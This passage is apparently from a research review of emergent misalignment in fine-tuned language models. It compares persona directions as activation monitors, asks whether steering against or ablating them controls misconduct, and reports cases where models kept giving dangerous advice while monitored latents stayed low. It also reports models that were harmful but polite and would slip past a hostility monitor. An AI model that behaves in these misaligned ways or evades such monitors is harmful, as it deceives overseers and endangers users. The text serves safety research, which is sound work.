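Wang and colleagues point out that their case was relatively easy. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, a judge could easily recognise it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. When they ranked latents using only the training data, without the misalignment test, the toxic persona latent and three sarcastic ones were still among the top 100. But someone would have had to recognise that these latents mattered without knowing what the model would do.

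### Misalignment without the voice

A single direction is a good monitor only if different kinds of misalignment move the model along it. A draft posted online reports a test of this on six fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Two were trained on bad medical advice, and one each on risky financial advice, encouragement of dangerous sports, malicious answers, and answers that were helpful but full of swearing.

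The swearing model would probably cause a false alarm. It was verbally aggressive but still mostly gave helpful information, and its lapses tended towards selfishness more than serious harm. The model trained on malicious answers was openly and theatrically evil. A monitor that responded to hostile tone would presumably flag both models, although the draft does not include a test of the standard evil direction on either.

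The author computed a direction for each model, then averaged the two medical directions and, separately, the swearing and malicious ones. The angle between the two averages was 100.2 degrees, a cosine of about −0.18. If bad medical training shifted a model by 10 units along the medical average, its projection onto the swearing and malicious average would fall by about 1.8. A monitor based on hostile answers would then show a slight improvement while the model was learning to give dangerous advice.

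The draft's introduction describes a dominant shared component that accounts for 60% to 80% of the similarity between the directions, but its results section argues for independent mechanisms with no shared core. The reported angles fit separate clusters better than a shared component. However, the draft relies on a single training run for each model, and the directions come from the layers where steering worked best, which varied slightly between models. Each direction also comes from comparing a model's activations on harmful and neutral prompts, so it may partly reflect how the model processes a harmful request.

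Other experiments suggest that training on different kinds of bad advice changes models in similar ways. In Qwen2.5-14B, Nadaf compared the shifts in activations caused by training on bad medical, financial and sports advice. After Nadaf removed what any fine-tuning would produce, the shifts had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random controls. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* reports that misalignment in a model trained on dangerous sports advice fell from 20.2% to 4.5% when researchers removed from its activations a direction taken from a model trained on bad medical advice. These results count against the draft's separation of medical from sports misalignment, but they don't address its more important contrast between bad advice and a hostile manner.

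Behavioural tests can also hide such differences if they produce only a single score. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and scored them separately for eight kinds of misbehaviour: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could misbehave in very different ways.

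This matters for calibrating a monitor. Suppose one model has become abusive and another deceptive, and both score 10% on a general test. A monitor that uses a direction encoding tone may detect the first and miss the second, but a researcher who looks only at the general score would not know which kind the monitor misses. The eight-part benchmark can be used to check for this. If movement along an evil direction predicts abuse much better than it predicts deception or sycophancy, the direction is mainly useful for detecting hostile models. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, so any one model's profile may partly reflect chance.

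The general score is uncertain. When Gupta and colleagues rescored existing answers with different judges and cut-offs, misalignment rates ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. The 6% threshold that Nghiem and colleagues used falls inside that range, so the choice of judge could affect whether an alarm counts as false. In their data, however, a second judge agreed on which of the 36 runs were dangerous.

### Removing the voice and leaving the conduct

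To suppress a direction v completely, researchers subtract an activation's component along it:

a ← a − (a · v)v / ‖v‖²

If an answer differs from ordinary ones in only one respect, suppressing v removes a share of the difference equal to the squared cosine between v and the direction for that respect. In the earlier numerical example, the evil direction had a cosine of 0.76 with tone and 0.13 with valuing harm. Suppressing it would remove 58% of a purely tonal difference but less than 2% of a difference in valuing harm, so the model would sound much less villainous while its preferences stayed almost the same.

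Removing v from a layer's activations would make their projection onto v zero, so v could no longer serve as a monitor at that layer. If v encodes a hostile tone, people would also lose a warning, because bad advice is easier to recognise when it sounds hostile than when it is polite.

The whole-character account gives more reason for optimism, since weakening the character should weaken both its manner and its aims. Wang and colleagues found that steering misaligned models away from the toxic persona latent lowered their misalignment scores, which count illegal and unethical recommendations as well as malicious intent. This suggests that some of the models' conduct changed, but their tone presumably changed too and may have influenced the judge. We would need a crossed test to separate the two effects.

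Training can certainly suppress the internal signs of a bad character while some harmful conduct continues. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, selected 20 latents that could both cause misalignment in a normal model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on bad advice or insecure code, with a penalty for moving these latents in the harmful direction. For latents that normally rise with misalignment, the penalty was

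β Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the latent's activation in the model under training, z₀ is its activation in the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over six kinds of training data, broad misalignment fell by 93%, while the models' performance on the narrow task fell by only 4%.

The narrow task, however, was to give bad advice or write insecure code. That was deliberate, because Ustaomeroglu and Qu wanted to show that they could stop the misbehaviour from spreading without preventing the model from learning. But the models therefore went on doing harm in one area while the latents associated with misalignment stayed low, so anyone monitoring those latents would have seen little wrong.

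When training continued, the broad misalignment gradually returned. A new search of the same layer found latents outside the original 20 that could now produce it, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower.

Steering can also strengthen the ordinary assistant persona instead of suppressing a villainous one. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an "assistant persona" latent whose activation fell more than any other latent's in misaligned models. Steering with it worked better than steering with any other latent, bringing both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. A drop in its activation might also reveal a polite but harmful model that a hostility monitor would miss, provided that the model has moved away from the assistant persona and isn't just imitating it.

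### When removing "evil" makes a model worse

Suppressing an evil direction can make a model more misaligned. In *Intrinsic Guardrails* (ICML 2026), Aneja, Mittal and colleagues found that removing an "Evil" persona vector from the activations raised misalignment rates above 40%, while amplifying it reduced them to less than 3%. They conclude that the direction acts as a guardrail against emergent misalignment.

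This seems to contradict *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, in which removing a direction reduced misalignment. Mixing up which end of the direction counts as evil can't explain the difference, because removing v has the same effect as removing −v.

The two results are compatible if the models start on different sides of zero. For example, an ordinary model might have a projection of −3 on an axis from good to evil, and fine-tuning might move it to −1. Removing the direction would then set the projection to 0, which is closer to the evil end, while doubling the existing component would move it to −2, back towards where it started. Keeping the direction helps in this case because the model's activations normally point away from evil. But if the axis comes from comparing a misaligned model with an ordinary one, the ordinary model may be near 0 and the misaligned one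 at 3, so removing the direction would bring the misaligned model back close to the ordinary one.

Another possibility is that a model uses the direction to recognise evil. Models that represent a request as more harmful are more likely to refuse it, and Claude avoided options whose descriptions had the "hostile" vector added. Removing the direction might leave a model less able to notice that an answer is malicious. In either case, a developer who deleted the direction because of its name could make the model more dangerous.

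Steering a model away from misalignment during training can make it more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned all the weights of two Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice while steering them away from a misalignment direction. Misalignment rose from about 24% to 50% in the 7B model and from about 19% to 28% in the 32B model. Steering with random vectors of the same size caused no increase.

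The likely explanation is that the weights learn to compensate for the steering. Suppose the training data favour a projection of 2, and the researchers subtract 1 throughout training. The weights then have to produce 3, which remains when the steering stops. In preventative steering, the researchers instead add 1 during training, so the weights need to produce only 1.

Compensation doesn't always cancel the intervention's effect. Drake and Eberstadt reduced misalignment from training on insecure code by keeping that training from moving the model along the direction. In a model already trained on overtly harmful data, removing the direction cut misalignment from 21% to 10%. Removing a direction at one stage can therefore help even though steering against it at another can do harm.

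### Predicting a behaviour and controlling it

A direction predicts a behaviour if its readings are higher when the behaviour occurs, and controls it if changing the activation along the direction changes the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues point out that the best vector for predicting a behaviour may not be the best for controlling it. If every misaligned model in a sample both swears and gives bad advice, a direction for swearing predicts the bad advice, but steering against it might only reduce the swearing. A direction that fails to steer a behaviour can therefore still be useful for monitoring it.

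*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied probes from the original models to models further trained on harmless data. Of the 40 training runs it followed step by step, 22 ended with weaker refusals. The probes still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, so the models continued to represent harm even when they refused less. A monitor that detects whether a model recognises evil may therefore reveal little about whether the model will comply with an evil request.

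A direction can also steer a model whose own direction is very different. In the online draft, the swearing and malicious directions were far from the medical ones, but steering with them was 57% to 64% effective at increasing misalignment in the models trained on bad advice. Directions from the advice models were only 12% to 15% effective in the swearing and malicious models. A hostile direction might therefore be poor at detecting dangerous medical advice but still make a model more dangerous when used for steering.

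Nadaf's results show that control also depends on when the speaker directions are removed. Removing them throughout fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, but removing them only while an already fine-tuned model wrote its answers eliminated just 36% of it. The directions were apparently necessary for the misalignment to form, but much of it no longer depended on them.

A monitor also needs a direction that keeps its meaning after training. Aneja and colleagues found that the arrangement of personality directions was very stable, and that vectors from an ordinary model could still regulate misalignment in versions of it that had undergone harmful fine-tuning. But *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-235B, the activations produced by different persona prompts varied along fewer dimensions after harmful training, especially in the last layers. Both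 findings could be true if the main directions survive while finer distinctions between characters disappear. In that case, a general evil direction might still work, but one meant to tell a sadist from a swindler would be less reliable.

Tests of a steered model should include prompts that invite the old behaviour. Nadaf edited a misaligned model's weights to remove the speaker directions, then gave it a prompt designed to bring the bad behaviour back. The model's preference for misaligned answers rose again, past the threshold Nadaf had set for a relapse. A test that looked only at the model's ordinary answers would have missed this.
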